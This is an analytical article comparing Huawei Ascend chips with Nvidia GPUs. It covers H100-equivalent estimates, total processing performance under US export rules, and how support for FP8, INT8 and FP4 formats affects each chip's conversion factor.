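Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2024 output at 180,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 130,000 to 240,000. The 910B accounts for 140,000 of that and the 910C for 40,000. For 2025, it estimates 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Of that, 70,000 comes from the 910B and 460,000 from the 910C. Huawei's output in H100e therefore almost tripled, while the number of chips rose by less than 80 percent.

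The 2025 interval is also narrower relative to the estimate. It extends about 16 percent either way, compared with about 30 percent for 2024, partly because Epoch's range for the 910C's rating is much tighter than its range for the 910B's. Analysts disagreed more about 2025 than about 2024, but the interval leaves out most of that disagreement.

Even with the highest rating for both chip types, Bernstein's count of 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs converts to only 424,000 H100e, which is below the bottom of Epoch's 90 percent interval. The Commerce Department's 200,000 chips would convert to at most 162,000 H100e, and only if all of them were 910Cs. Epoch's interval therefore depends on SemiAnalysis's count being about right. There are good reasons to accept that count, but a reader who assumes the interval covers the whole debate about Huawei's output will be far too confident.

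The interval also leaves out uncertainty about which measure to use. Every run of the model compares chips by peak 8-bit operations and treats the 910C's INT8 operations as equal to the H100's FP8 operations, an equivalence that is open to dispute. Using another measure would shift the whole interval.

Epoch revises its dataset when better evidence appears. The original *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) put the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at about 2.5 million, and Epoch cut this to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure. The Huawei estimates did not change between that version and the later one that added Cambricon. Epoch's list of datasets shows a further update on 24 November 2026 but mentions no change to Huawei's numbers, and Epoch still used 800,000 chips for 2025 in its forecast for 2026. The estimate of 530,000 H100e therefore probably still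 stands.

The method hasn't changed much. In its November 2026 page on the Horinger data centre, Epoch AI equates 81,000 H100e with 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, which is 81,000 times the H100's dense rating. Epoch also expects a new building with room for 100,000 Ascend 950DTs to open in 2028. It assumes that about 76 percent of the space will be filled and adds 37,000 H100e for the building, a little under 0.5 per installed chip.

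A factor of about 0.5 for the 950 series comes from Huawei's announced rating of 1,000 trillion FP8 operations per second. Epoch's total of 880,000 H100e for 2026 appears to rest on the same rating, since 1.07 million 950s at 0.505 and 430,000 910Cs at 0.79 add up to that total. But most versions of the 950 are slower than Huawei announced. With the ratings Lockwood lists, the same chips would make between 774,000 and 855,000 H100e, depending on which versions Huawei ships. So the 2026 total is probably 3 to 14 percent too high even on Epoch's own measure.

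### Mixing sparse and dense ratings

A much larger error comes from dividing a dense rating by a sparse one. The H100's sparse 8-bit rating is 3,958 trillion operations per second, twice its dense rating. An analyst who divides the 910C's dense rating of 1,504 trillion by the H100's sparse rating gets a factor of 0.38 instead of 0.76. For 600,000 chips, the total falls from 456,000 H100e to 228,000. That difference is larger than the full width of Epoch's interval for 2025.

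This mistake is easy to make because 1,979 trillion is both the H100's dense rating for 8-bit numbers and its sparse rating for 16-bit numbers. Someone who divides the 910C's FP16 rating by the H100's sparse 16-bit rating will also halve the factor. Confusing the formats can also make the factor too high. Dividing the 910C's INT8 rating by the H100's dense FP16 rating, 989 trillion, gives 1.52, which would make the 910C about 50% faster than an H100.

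If a source gives results both per chip and per unit of peak throughput, dividing the first by the second shows which peak rating it used. Zuo and colleagues compare their system with an H100 that processes 6,288 prompt tokens per second, or 3.18 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second of peak throughput. That implies a peak of about 1,977 trillion operations per second, so they correctly used the dense 8-bit rating.

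Aggregate figures often can't be checked in this way. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 PFLOPS at the end of 2025. The comment doesn't specify the number format or whether the figure is dense or sparse. The total would be 1.6 million H100e if the figure is for dense 16-bit operations, 800,000 if it is for dense 8-bit or sparse 16-bit operations, and 400,000 if it is for sparse 8-bit operations.

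### The case for and against peak throughput

The main argument for using peak throughput is that chipmakers or outside analysts have published a rating for almost every AI chip. Once the format and sparsity match, the ratings measure roughly the same thing, so chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei can be added together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e, of which Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would be less than 5 percent. No test of real workloads covers so many chips, and test results change whenever someone improves the software.

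Epoch AI calls operations per second the single most useful metric, because performing operations is what AI chips are for. It is also the natural unit for training, since researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of operations it takes:

**operations in a training run = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds**

Utilization is the share of peak performance that the chips achieve. In July 2025, when Huawei was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 Ascends that year, Epoch AI calculated that those chips could in theory perform about 10²⁸ operations a year. That matches 400,000 910Cs running all year at their full FP16 rating, which is 100% utilization.

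The main argument against this measure is that no chip sustains its peak. Epoch cites tests in which the H100 reached 70 to 75 percent of its 16-bit rating when it did nothing but multiply matrices, and chips usually achieve less on whole models. But the conversion factor is wrong only if one chip falls further short of its peak than the other. The factor is still 0.76 if the 910C and the H100 both achieve 40 percent of their peaks, but it would be 0.57 if the 910C achieved only 30 percent while the H100 achieved 40.

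The original Ascend 910 was rated at 320 trillion FP16 operations per second, compared with 312 trillion for Nvidia's A100. This method would count it as 1.03 A100s, but CSET reports that it fell short of the A100 in practice.

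## Converting by total processing performance, the measure in US export rules

Total processing performance (TPP) mostly removes the need to choose a number format when comparing chips by peak operations per second. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on, so one 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit operations. The US government uses TPP to decide which AI chips need an export licence, and McGuire used it to compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's. For the 910C, TPP and 8-bit throughput give the same conversion factor, about 0.8. For Nvidia's B300, TPP gives a factor 50% higher than 8-bit throughput does.

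### The definition

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, defined total processing performance in October 2023 under entry 3A090 of its control list. The formula is "2 × 'MacTOPS' × 'bit length of the operation'". Exporters calculate this for each processing unit on a chip and add the results.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip could perform each second at its theoretical peak. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is the basic step in multiplying matrices. Chipmakers usually count it as two operations, and the 2 in the formula follows that convention. Published ratings already include the 2, so anyone working from a data sheet should leave it out:

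**TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length**

The H100's dense 8-bit rating of 1,979 trillion gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Applying the 2 again would give almost 31,700.

The bit length is that of the longest number being multiplied, so multiplying a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit input counts as a 16-bit operation. If a chip has different TPPs in different formats, the rules use the highest one, excluding sparse ratings.

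The Bureau of Industry and Security bases total processing performance (TPP) on the highest speed the manufacturer claims. This makes TPP easy to look up, but only as reliable as the claim. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes how a designer could misstate a chip's performance to the factory making it, and the factory may be unable to check the figure from the design file. The Bureau therefore turned to the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, which factories can verify.

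### The thresholds

The Bureau's 2023 thresholds combine TPP with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Only dies with non-planar transistors, the kind used in advanced chips, count towards the area. A chip is controlled if it fits any row of the table.

| Control entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
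| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The density test catches small, efficient chips, which a buyer could otherwise install in larger numbers to reach the same total performance. Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

Nvidia's A100, the chip on which the US based its original 2022 limit, has a TPP of 4,992, just above the main threshold. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400. To fall outside the last row of the table, it also needs a performance density below 3.2, which at that TPP requires a die area of more than 740 square millimetres. A cut-down version of a very large chip can meet this requirement even though a small chip with the same TPP would not.

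Each of the 910C's two dies has a TPP of about 6,000, so a foreign factory can't avoid the threshold by supplying the dies separately. The slowest 910B, at 280 trillion 16-bit operations per second, has a TPP of 4,480, which is below the threshold. But if its die is about as large as one of the 910C's, its performance density is about 6.7, so 3A090.a still covers it.

The US government began using TPP in new ways in 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the 2023 thresholds but changed how officials review applications to export some of the chips above them to China. Since January, officials have reviewed applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter meets several other conditions. The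 H200's TPP of 15,832 is well below the limit. The rule also names AMD's MI325X, whose close relative, the MI300X, has a TPP of 20,912, just below the limit. According to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, a new 25 percent tariff applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and enough memory bandwidth.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, applies the measure to whole data centres. It restricts the supply of advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the limit at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, which can be spread across several linked data centres. The guide lists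 no new thresholds for individual chips, so the 2023 thresholds appear to still apply.

CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulations from August 2026, tells licence applicants to calculate aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of every chip. If the Bureau does the same for data centres, an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000 equals about 758 H100s. Adding up TPP, like adding up H100-equivalents, assumes that enough weak chips can match a strong one.

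### What each chip scores

A chip's conversion factor is its TPP divided by the H100's 15,832. The table uses the ratings from the earlier sections, in trillions of dense operations per second.

| Chip | Rating used | TPP | Conversion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 at 16 bits | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| Ascend 910B | 320 at 16 bits | 5,120 | 0.32 |
| Ascend 950, as announced | 1,000 at 8 bits | 8,000 | 0.51 |
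| Ascend 910C, lowest rating | 752 at 16 bits | 12,032 | 0.76 |
| Ascend 910C, SemiAnalysis's rating | 780 at 16 bits | 12,480 | 0.79 |
| Ascend 910C, highest rating | 800 at 16 bits | 12,800 | 0.81 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia B300, without FP4 | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | 2.27 |
| Nvidia B300, with FP4 | 13,500 at 4 bits | 54,000 | 3.41 |

Most chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so their TPP is the same in every format. The 910C performs 752 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,504 trillion at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 12,032 in both cases. If Huawei removed the 8-bit circuits, the chip's TPP would not change.

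Lacking FP8 therefore doesn't lower the 910C's TPP. The formula also treats integer and floating-point operations alike. The Bureau of Industry and Security says, for example, that a chip reaches the 4,800 threshold with either 600 trillion integer operations at 8 bits or 300 trillion floating-point operations at 16 bits. This makes TPP a reasonable measure of how much arithmetic hardware a chip contains, but a worse guide to how fast the chip will run a model whose developers chose a format it doesn't support.

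For Huawei's 2025 output, converting by TPP instead of 8-bit throughput makes almost no difference. Epoch's counts of 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, at 5,120 and 12,480 TPP per chip, come to about 538,000 H100e. Epoch's own estimate, based on 8-bit throughput, is 530,000.

### Chips whose speed does not double

The B300's FP4 rating is three times its FP8 rating, so its TPP rises from 36,000 at 8 bits to 54,000 at 4 bits, and the Bureau's rule counts the higher figure. A 910C is equivalent to a third of a B300 at the 8-bit score but less than a quarter at the 4-bit score, even though a B300 running an FP8 model gets no benefit from the extra FP4 speed. About 333 B300s would reach the new limit on data centres at the 8-bit score, compared with about 222 at the 4-bit score.

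Some Chinese chips are less than twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so their 16-bit rating sets their TPP. Cambricon's Siyuan 590, for example, has a TPP of 5,520 in FP16 and 4,096 in INT8. Its conversion factor is 0.35 by TPP but 0.26 by 8-bit throughput.

Huawei's 950 series shows a milder form of the same pattern. Lockwood's reference page lists the slowest version at 425 trillion operations per second in FP16, 804 trillion in FP8 and 1,561 trillion in FP4, for TPPs of 6,800, 6,432 and 6,244. These ratings fit a fixed 46 trillion operations per second plus 379 trillion in FP16 that doubles each time the number length halves. The faster versions fit the same pattern with larger values. This is probably because Huawei includes the vector units in its ratings, as CSET found it did for the 910B, and these units do not speed up with shorter numbers.

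Under the highest-value rule, the 950PR has a TPP of 6,800 or 7,776, depending on the version, and the 950DT has a TPP between 6,800 and 8,752. These figures are about 6 percent higher than those calculated from the 8-bit ratings. Only the fastest 950DT exceeds the 8,000 implied by Huawei's announcement.

Huawei may soon benefit from the FP4 effect too. Tom's Hardware reported in September 2026 that the planned Ascend 960PR would have double the FP4 performance people had expected. If that is a dense rating and the chip's other ratings stay as planned, its TPP will also double.

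### McGuire's comparison of chips

McGuire used the roadmaps that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025 to compare the best chip each company sold, or planned to sell, from 2023 to 2029. He found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best at the end of 2025, and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

The ratio of five depends on using the American chip's FP4 score. Huawei's best chip was the 910C, so an American chip would need a TPP of at least 60,000 to be five times as powerful. The B300 comes fairly close, since its FP4 score of 54,000 is 4.2 to 4.5 times the 910C's TPP. Using its 8-bit score, the B300 is at most three times as powerful.

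McGuire is only partly right when he writes that relying on TPP leaves out the benefits of FP8 and FP4, and that including them would widen the American lead. His comparison does not account for the 910C's lack of FP8, but a third of the B300's TPP already comes from its unusually fast FP4. Adding a bonus for FP4 to the ratio of five would therefore count some of that advantage twice.

The ratio of seventeen is less certain because it compares chips that neither company had released, and some of the Nvidia figures were SemiAnalysis projections. McGuire expected Huawei to first beat the H200 with the Ascend 960, in the last quarter of 2027. Huawei has since moved the 960DT up to the first quarter of that year. TPP also adds up the performance of all the dies in a package, so a ratio between chips partly reflects how much silicon each company puts in a package.

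The amount of silicon matters especially for McGuire's finding that Huawei's 2026 chips are weaker than its 2025 chip. The 950's announced TPP of 8,000 is 34 to 38 percent lower than the 910C's. McGuire reads this as a possible sign of manufacturing trouble in China, and also suggests that TSMC may have made most or all of the 910Bs and 910Cs.

But the 950's compute dies are also about 40 percent smaller. Counting only the compute dies, the 950 has a performance density of about 10 at its announced performance, and the 910C has between 9 and 9.6. Each square millimetre therefore does about as much as before, and the chip is weaker because it contains less silicon. That still fits McGuire's suggestion of manufacturing trouble, since a company with plenty of good large dies would have less reason to shrink them, but it doesn't show that Huawei's designs have got worse.

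Smaller dies could even increase Huawei's total output. At the defect rate in Epoch's illustration, a wafer would yield more than three times as many working 950 dies as 910C dies. Each 950 die has about two-thirds the TPP of a 910C die, so the wafer's total TPP would more than double.

### McGuire's production shares

To compare total output, McGuire multiplied each chip's TPP by the number of chips he expected each company to make. For 2025, he assumed that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips, 80 percent from the Blackwell generation and the rest from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. He assumed that Nvidia's production would then grow by 50 percent a year, and that each new chip would make up 20 percent of production in its first year and 80 percent in its second.

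| Year | Huawei, median case | Huawei, aggressive case | Nvidia | Huawei's share of Nvidia's TPP, median | Huawei's share, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 910Cs | 800,000 910Cs | 4.5 million | under 3% | about 5% |
| 2026 | 500,000 910Cs and 500,000 950s | 1 million of each | 6.75 million | about 2% | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million 950s | 4 million 950s | 10.1 million | 1% | 2% |

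The median share for 2026 is half the aggressive one, because the aggressive case doubles every Huawei figure.

Nvidia's FP4 ratings also affect this conversion. At a TPP of 12,800 each, 800,000 910Cs have a combined TPP of 10.2 billion. If every Blackwell chip counts as a B300 with a TPP of 54,000, Nvidia's 2025 total is about 209 billion and Huawei's total is 4.9 percent of Nvidia's, which matches McGuire's figure. If Blackwell chips count at 36,000, Nvidia's total falls to 144 billion and Huawei's rises to 7.1 percent of it.

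Epoch's central estimate for 2025 is now 800,000 chips, the same as McGuire's aggressive figure, but his conclusion still holds. Epoch's count includes 200,000 of the weaker 910Bs, so the combined TPP is about 8.5 billion. That is 4.1 percent of Nvidia's total with FP4 and 5.9 percent without it, compared with 2.5 percent for McGuire's median case with FP4. Huawei would have needed about 4 million 910Cs to reach even a quarter of Nvidia's total with FP4.

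The change removes the safety margin that McGuire meant the aggressive case to provide. He doubled his ordinary estimate to get that case, and doubling today's would give 1.6 million chips in 2025. If all of them were 910Cs, Huawei's share would be about 10 percent with FP4. Even if no package failed, those chips would have needed 12.8 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, almost all of the 13 million that China had acquired. So 10 percent is a generous upper limit for 2025 on McGuire's measure.

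His aggressive case for 2026 still looks aggressive. It gives Huawei a combined TPP of about 21 billion, compared with about 10 billion in his median case and about 14 billion in Epoch's forecast of 430,000 910Cs and 1.07 million 950s.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an article for Epoch AI, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 4 percent as much total compute as Nvidia. This matches McGuire's aggressive share for 2026, but partly by coincidence, because he assumes more chips from both companies. He assumes 2 million Ascends to Epoch's 1.5 million, and 6.75 million Nvidia chips to Epoch's 5.9 million. He also gives the newest Nvidia chips credit for FP4. His 4 percent implies that Nvidia will produce around 33 million H100e in 2026, while Epoch estimates 23 million. Epoch's Huawei forecast is less than 3 percent of McGuire's Nvidia total.

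McGuire compared only the two largest companies, Nvidia and Huawei. He estimated that Google's chips would add 34 percent to Nvidia's total in 2025 and that Cambricon's would add 12 percent to Huawei's. The Cambricon estimate assumed 300,000 chips, but the company produced about 128,000 that year, which would add only about 5 percent. Including Google and Cambricon would lower the aggressive share for 2025 from 5 percent to just under 4.

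The 2027 forecast is the most out of date, because McGuire assumed that Huawei would make only 950s that year. If half of the 4 million chips in his aggressive case were 960s with about the same TPP as an H200, Huawei's total would rise by half and its share would be about 3 percent.

The earlier launch matters more for his claim that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. A hundredfold increase from 800,000 chips would be 80 million. That many 950s would provide about 40 percent of Nvidia's total, as he says, while the same number of 960s would provide almost 80 percent. But 80 million is more than fifty times as many Ascends as Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

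## Number formats that some Ascend chips lack

The 910C can't compute in FP8. Its score under the US measure would be the same if it could, but the difference matters to users. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, and anyone who wants to run them at full speed on a 910C must first convert them to another format. A 910C counts as about 0.8 or about 0.4 of an H100, depending on how an analyst treats the missing format.

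### Which chips support which formats

Huawei's *Matmul使用说明*, a guide to matrix multiplication for Ascend developers, lists the number formats that each generation of chips accepts. The 910B and 910C, which the guide covers under the product names Atlas A2 and Atlas A3, accept 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point numbers, INT8, and 4-bit integers (INT4), but not FP8 or FP4. The 950PR and 950DT accept both FP8 and FP4, along with HiF8, Huawei's own 8-bit floating-point format. SemiAnalysis lists an FP8 rating but no FP4 rating for Nvidia's H100, and both for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

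| Chip | FP16 and BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B and 910C | yes | no | no |
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT | yes | yes | yes |
| Nvidia H100, H200 and H20 | yes | yes | no |
| Nvidia B300 | yes | yes | yes |

Xu did not list INT8 among the formats of Huawei's new chips, but the developer guide includes it for the 950, and Lockwood gives the 950PR the same speed in INT8 as in FP8. A model already converted to INT8 for the 910C can therefore use the 950's fast circuits too.

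A chip without native support for a format can imitate it. A program can store numbers in FP8 or FP4 to save memory, then convert them to 16 bits before multiplying them at 16-bit speed. Huawei did this in *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), using a cluster of 512 Ascend 910B3 chips. The researchers imitated 4-bit formats exactly but ran every matrix multiplication in BF16. They could measure how FP4 affects a model's accuracy, but they reported no speeds because the chips could not show a speed-up.

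### Three scores for the 910C

An analyst can compare the 910C with the H100 in three ways, each for a different workload. Throughput is in trillions of dense operations per second, and the ranges run from the lowest to the highest published 910C rating.

| 910C rating | H100 rating | Conversion factor | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 752–800 in FP16 | 989 in FP16 | 0.76–0.81 | Both chips train or run a model in 16 bits |
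| 1,504–1,600 in INT8 | 1,979 in FP8 | 0.76–0.81 | Both chips run a model in 8 bits, after someone has converted it to INT8 for the 910C |
| 752–800 in FP16 | 1,979 in FP8 | 0.38–0.40 | The H100 uses FP8 and the 910C has to use 16 bits |

The press most often compares the chips at 16-bit precision. TrendForce (2025), for example, cites 800 trillion FP16 operations per second for the 910C and puts it at roughly 80 percent of an H100. The 16-bit comparison is still realistic for training. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) calls BF16 the de facto standard for training large models, although the paper's purpose is to promote FP8.

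Epoch AI has used two of the three methods. Its chip-sales dataset compares INT8 with FP8. Its 2026 report on Huawei uses FP16 for the 910C, which lacks FP8, and FP8 for the other chips. The choice of method makes almost no difference, because the 910C and the Nvidia chip it is compared with both run twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16.

The score of 0.4 assumes that the 910C's owner cannot use INT8 in place of FP8, which is mostly wrong for inference. It also assumes that the H100 runs twice as fast in FP8 as in 16 bits in practice, which is mostly wrong for training.

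### INT8 in place of FP8 for inference

INT8 has 256 evenly spaced values, the whole numbers from −128 to 127. To fit a list of numbers into that range, a program chooses a scale and rounds:

**stored integer = value ÷ scale, rounded to the nearest whole number**

**scale = largest absolute value in the list ÷ 127**

FP8 values are closer together near zero. In E4M3, the version with four exponent bits and three fraction bits, neighbouring values are about 0.002 apart near zero and 32 apart near the maximum of 448.

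Suppose most numbers in a list are close to 1, but one is 1,000. The INT8 scale is then about 7.9, so every 1 rounds to zero. In FP8, the scale is about 2.2, and a 1 comes back as roughly 0.98. Without the outlier, INT8 does better because it has more values to choose from. *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) counts 256 INT8 levels between −1 and 1 after scaling, compared with 113 for E4M3.

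Language models contain both kinds of list. Their weights mostly lie in a narrow range, while their activations (the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer) include large outliers. Zhao and colleagues at Huawei compared INT8 and FP8 on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and found that INT8 preserved the weights and the KV cache better but the activations worse.

These differences hardly affected the finished model. Qwen3-8B, with both weights and activations in 8 bits, kept more than 99 percent of its average benchmark score in every format Zhao and colleagues tried. Simple rounding to INT8 lowered the score of openPangu-7B, a Huawei model, by 0.5 percent. MXFP8, a version of FP8 that gives each block of 32 numbers its own scale, lowered it by 1.4 percent.

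Small blocks also help INT8, because an outlier then reduces the accuracy of only the few numbers that share its scale. In *INT v.s. FP*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure this problem with the crest factor, a group's largest absolute value divided by its root-mean-square value. They calculate that INT8 is more accurate than FP8 when the crest factor is below 7.55. In the model they tested, a quarter of the crest factors were above about 12 when a whole channel shared one scale, while three-quarters were below 3 with blocks of 32.

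The 910C can't take full advantage of this. Huawei's guide lists block-scaled multiplication only for the 950, and only with FP8 or FP4 numbers. On the 910C, software would have to apply the block scales separately, which takes time. When Huawei's engineers converted the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 to INT8, they instead used one scale per token for activations and one per channel for weights.

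Zuo and colleagues describe several steps they took to limit the damage from outliers:

- They searched for scales that kept each layer's output close to the original.
- They transformed some layers mathematically to spread out extreme values.
- They chose separate clipping limits for different blocks of weights.
- They added small corrections for the remaining errors.
- They left the most sensitive operations in BF16 or FP32.

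None of this required retraining the model.

Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow then compared the INT8 model with DeepSeek's own online service on 16 benchmarks. The INT8 model scored slightly lower on 11 and higher on 5, and its average was about 0.1 percentage points higher. Its largest loss was 0.73 points, on a test of factual questions in Chinese. Differences this small could easily be noise. The companies were testing their own work, but any serious loss of accuracy would probably have shown up across 16 benchmarks.

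For inference, comparing the 910C's INT8 rating with the H100's FP8 rating is fair, so the factor of about 0.8 holds as a comparison of peak speeds. Because the 910C lacks FP8, engineers have to convert a model to INT8 and check it before the chip can run it at full speed. A large cloud company can do that work once and use the result on thousands of chips.

### Training without FP8

Training is harder than inference in INT8 because it involves more rounding. Inference, or running a trained model, requires only the forward pass, in which each linear layer multiplies its activations by its weights. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight. Chen and colleagues count six rounding steps per layer in training and two in inference. Gradients also vary widely in size, so a coarse INT8 scale can round many of the small ones to zero.

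INT8 values range from −128 to +127, and Chen and colleagues found that this asymmetry pushed gradients slightly in the negative direction at every step. It rarely affects inference, but it made training worse. By leaving −128 unused and using blocks of 32 numbers, they trained models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters in INT8 with almost no loss of quality.

That is encouraging for the 910C, but those models are hundreds of times smaller than DeepSeek-R1, and the method relies on block scaling, which the 910C lacks in hardware. BF16 is the safer choice for a large training run on a 910C, so the factor of 0.4 seems appropriate when comparing the chip with an H100 that trains in FP8.

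But FP8 does not double the speed of training. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that FP8 raised utilization by only about 15 percent in training Ling-1T, a model with a trillion parameters. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed within 0.25 percent of the BF16 loss over 900 billion tokens.

*Apertus* (2025) reports a larger speedup from switching its 8-billion-parameter model to FP8 late in the training run. Throughput rose 26 percent, from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second per GPU. But after 300 billion tokens the loss rose substantially, and the team went back to its earlier format.

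The likely reason for these modest gains is that FP8 speeds up only some of the work. Both teams used it for the large multiplications in the linear layers, while other calculations and communication between chips took as long as before. If a fraction *f* of the time goes to operations that double in speed, then

**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* ÷ 2)**

A 26 percent gain is consistent with those operations taking about 42 percent of a run's time, and a 15 percent gain is consistent with them taking about 26 percent of the time.

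These results suggest that 0.6 to 0.7 is a better score for the 910C on the third workload. Its factor falls to that range from about 0.8 if an H100 trains 15 to 26 percent faster in FP8 than in BF16 and the 910C stays in BF16. This still assumes that both chips reach the same share of their 16-bit peak. A well-tuned FP8 run could speed up the H100 more, so 0.4 is best treated as a lower limit.

Huawei's projections for its own chips also imply that FP8 speeds up training less than the chips' ratings would predict. In his keynote, Xu projected that a cluster of 8,192 950DTs would train 17 times as fast as a cluster of 384 910Cs. The larger cluster has about 21 times as many chips, so each 950DT would train at about 0.8 times the speed of a 910C. If training speed were proportional to the ratings, a 950DT in FP8 would be about 1.3 times as fast as a 910C in BF16. Losses from connecting so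 many more chips may explain part of the shortfall.

### What FP4 does to the 950's score

The 950's score against the H100 roughly doubles if an analyst uses its FP4 rate instead of its FP8 rate. Huawei's announced FP8 rate of 1,000 trillion operations per second is 0.51 times the H100's FP8 rate, while its announced FP4 rate of 2,000 trillion is 1.01 times the H100's FP8 rate. The H100 has no FP4 rating, so the 950's FP4 rate can't be compared with an H100 rate in the same format. For the slowest version of the 950, the two ratios are 0.41 and 0.79.

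The higher score is fair only if the 950 can do the same job in FP4 that the H100 does in FP8, and the loss of accuracy at 4 bits is often too large to ignore. Zhao and colleagues converted models' weights and activations to four 4-bit formats and measured how much of its average BF16 benchmark score each model lost. "Best method" is the smallest loss among the techniques they tried, some of which reduce the effect of outliers.

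| Format | Native support | Qwen3-8B, simple rounding | Qwen3-8B, best method | openPangu-7B, simple rounding | openPangu-7B, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT4 | Ascend 910B and 910C | 72.3% | 68.7% | 67.4% | 49.0% |
| MXFP4 | Ascend 950, Nvidia Blackwell | 10.2% | 6.5% | 8.6% | 6.2% |
| NVFP4 | Nvidia Blackwell | 2.9% | 1.7% | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| HiF4 | Ascend 960 (planned) | 3.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

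Integers substitute well for floating-point numbers at 8 bits but very poorly at 4. Qwen3-8B solved 78 percent of the problems in a mathematics test in BF16 and less than 3 percent after simple rounding to INT4. The 910C's INT4 circuits therefore cannot substitute for Blackwell's FP4, at least with the coarse scales used in this test.

The floating-point formats also differ in how they scale numbers. MXFP4 gives each block of 32 numbers a scale that must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and a more precise scale, and Huawei's HiF4 uses three levels of scaling. The 950 supports MXFP4, the weakest of the three in this test, and Xu promised HiF4 for the 960. Huawei has an interest in HiF4 doing well, but its researchers also found that NVFP4 was slightly better on Qwen3-8B.

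Developers can reduce the loss by preparing a model for FP4 during training, as OpenAI did when it compressed the weights of its GPT-OSS models into MXFP4. But to reach the 950's full speed, the activations must be in FP4 too, because both matrices in an FP4 multiplication must use that format, according to Huawei's guide. A factor of 1.0 is therefore right only for models that can tolerate FP4 activations as well as FP4 weights.

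### The claim that a 950PR equals 2.8 H20s

Huawei claims that the 950PR is 2.8 times as fast as Nvidia's H20, but Tom's Hardware points out that this can't be verified, because the H20, a Hopper-generation chip, does not support FP4 natively. Any comparison that starts from the 950PR's FP4 speed has to use a different format for the H20.

The version of the 950PR in Huawei's Atlas 350 card performs 1,561 trillion FP4 operations per second, 5.3 times the H20's FP8 rate of about 297 trillion. When both chips use the same format, the ratio is 2.7 in FP8 (804 trillion against 297 trillion) and 2.9 in FP16 (425 trillion against 148 trillion). The 2.8 figure is therefore about right as a ratio of peak speeds in either of the formats that both chips support. Presenting it as an FP4 result is a mistake, because it could lead readers to assume that the 950PR's FP4 speed adds a further advantage,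 or that Huawei has tested the two chips on the same FP4 workload.

The H20 is also a low baseline. A chip with 2.7 times the FP8 throughput of an H20 has only 0.41 times that of an H100 or H200.

Tom's Hardware also places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200. This is true of memory capacity, since the 950PR has 112 or 128 gigabytes, compared with 80 for the H100 and 141 for the H200. But the 950PR has less than half the H100's memory bandwidth, and its peak arithmetic can't fall between theirs because the two Nvidia chips have identical ratings. The 950PR's announced FP4 rate is close to their FP8 rate, which may be why it seemed comparable to them.

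### Using the B300 as the reference chip

The B300 supports FP4, so it can be compared directly with the 950 in that format. Epoch AI compares the B300's 13.5 quadrillion operations per second with the 950's 2 quadrillion, a ratio of 6.75. In FP8, the figures are 4.5 quadrillion and 1 quadrillion, a ratio of 4.5. The table gives the conversion factor for each reference chip, using Huawei's announced ratings for the 950 and the lowest rating for the 910C. The B200 is an earlier Blackwell chip.

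| Comparison | H100 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 in FP8, reference in FP8 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 950 in FP4, reference in FP4 | – | 0.22 | 0.15 |
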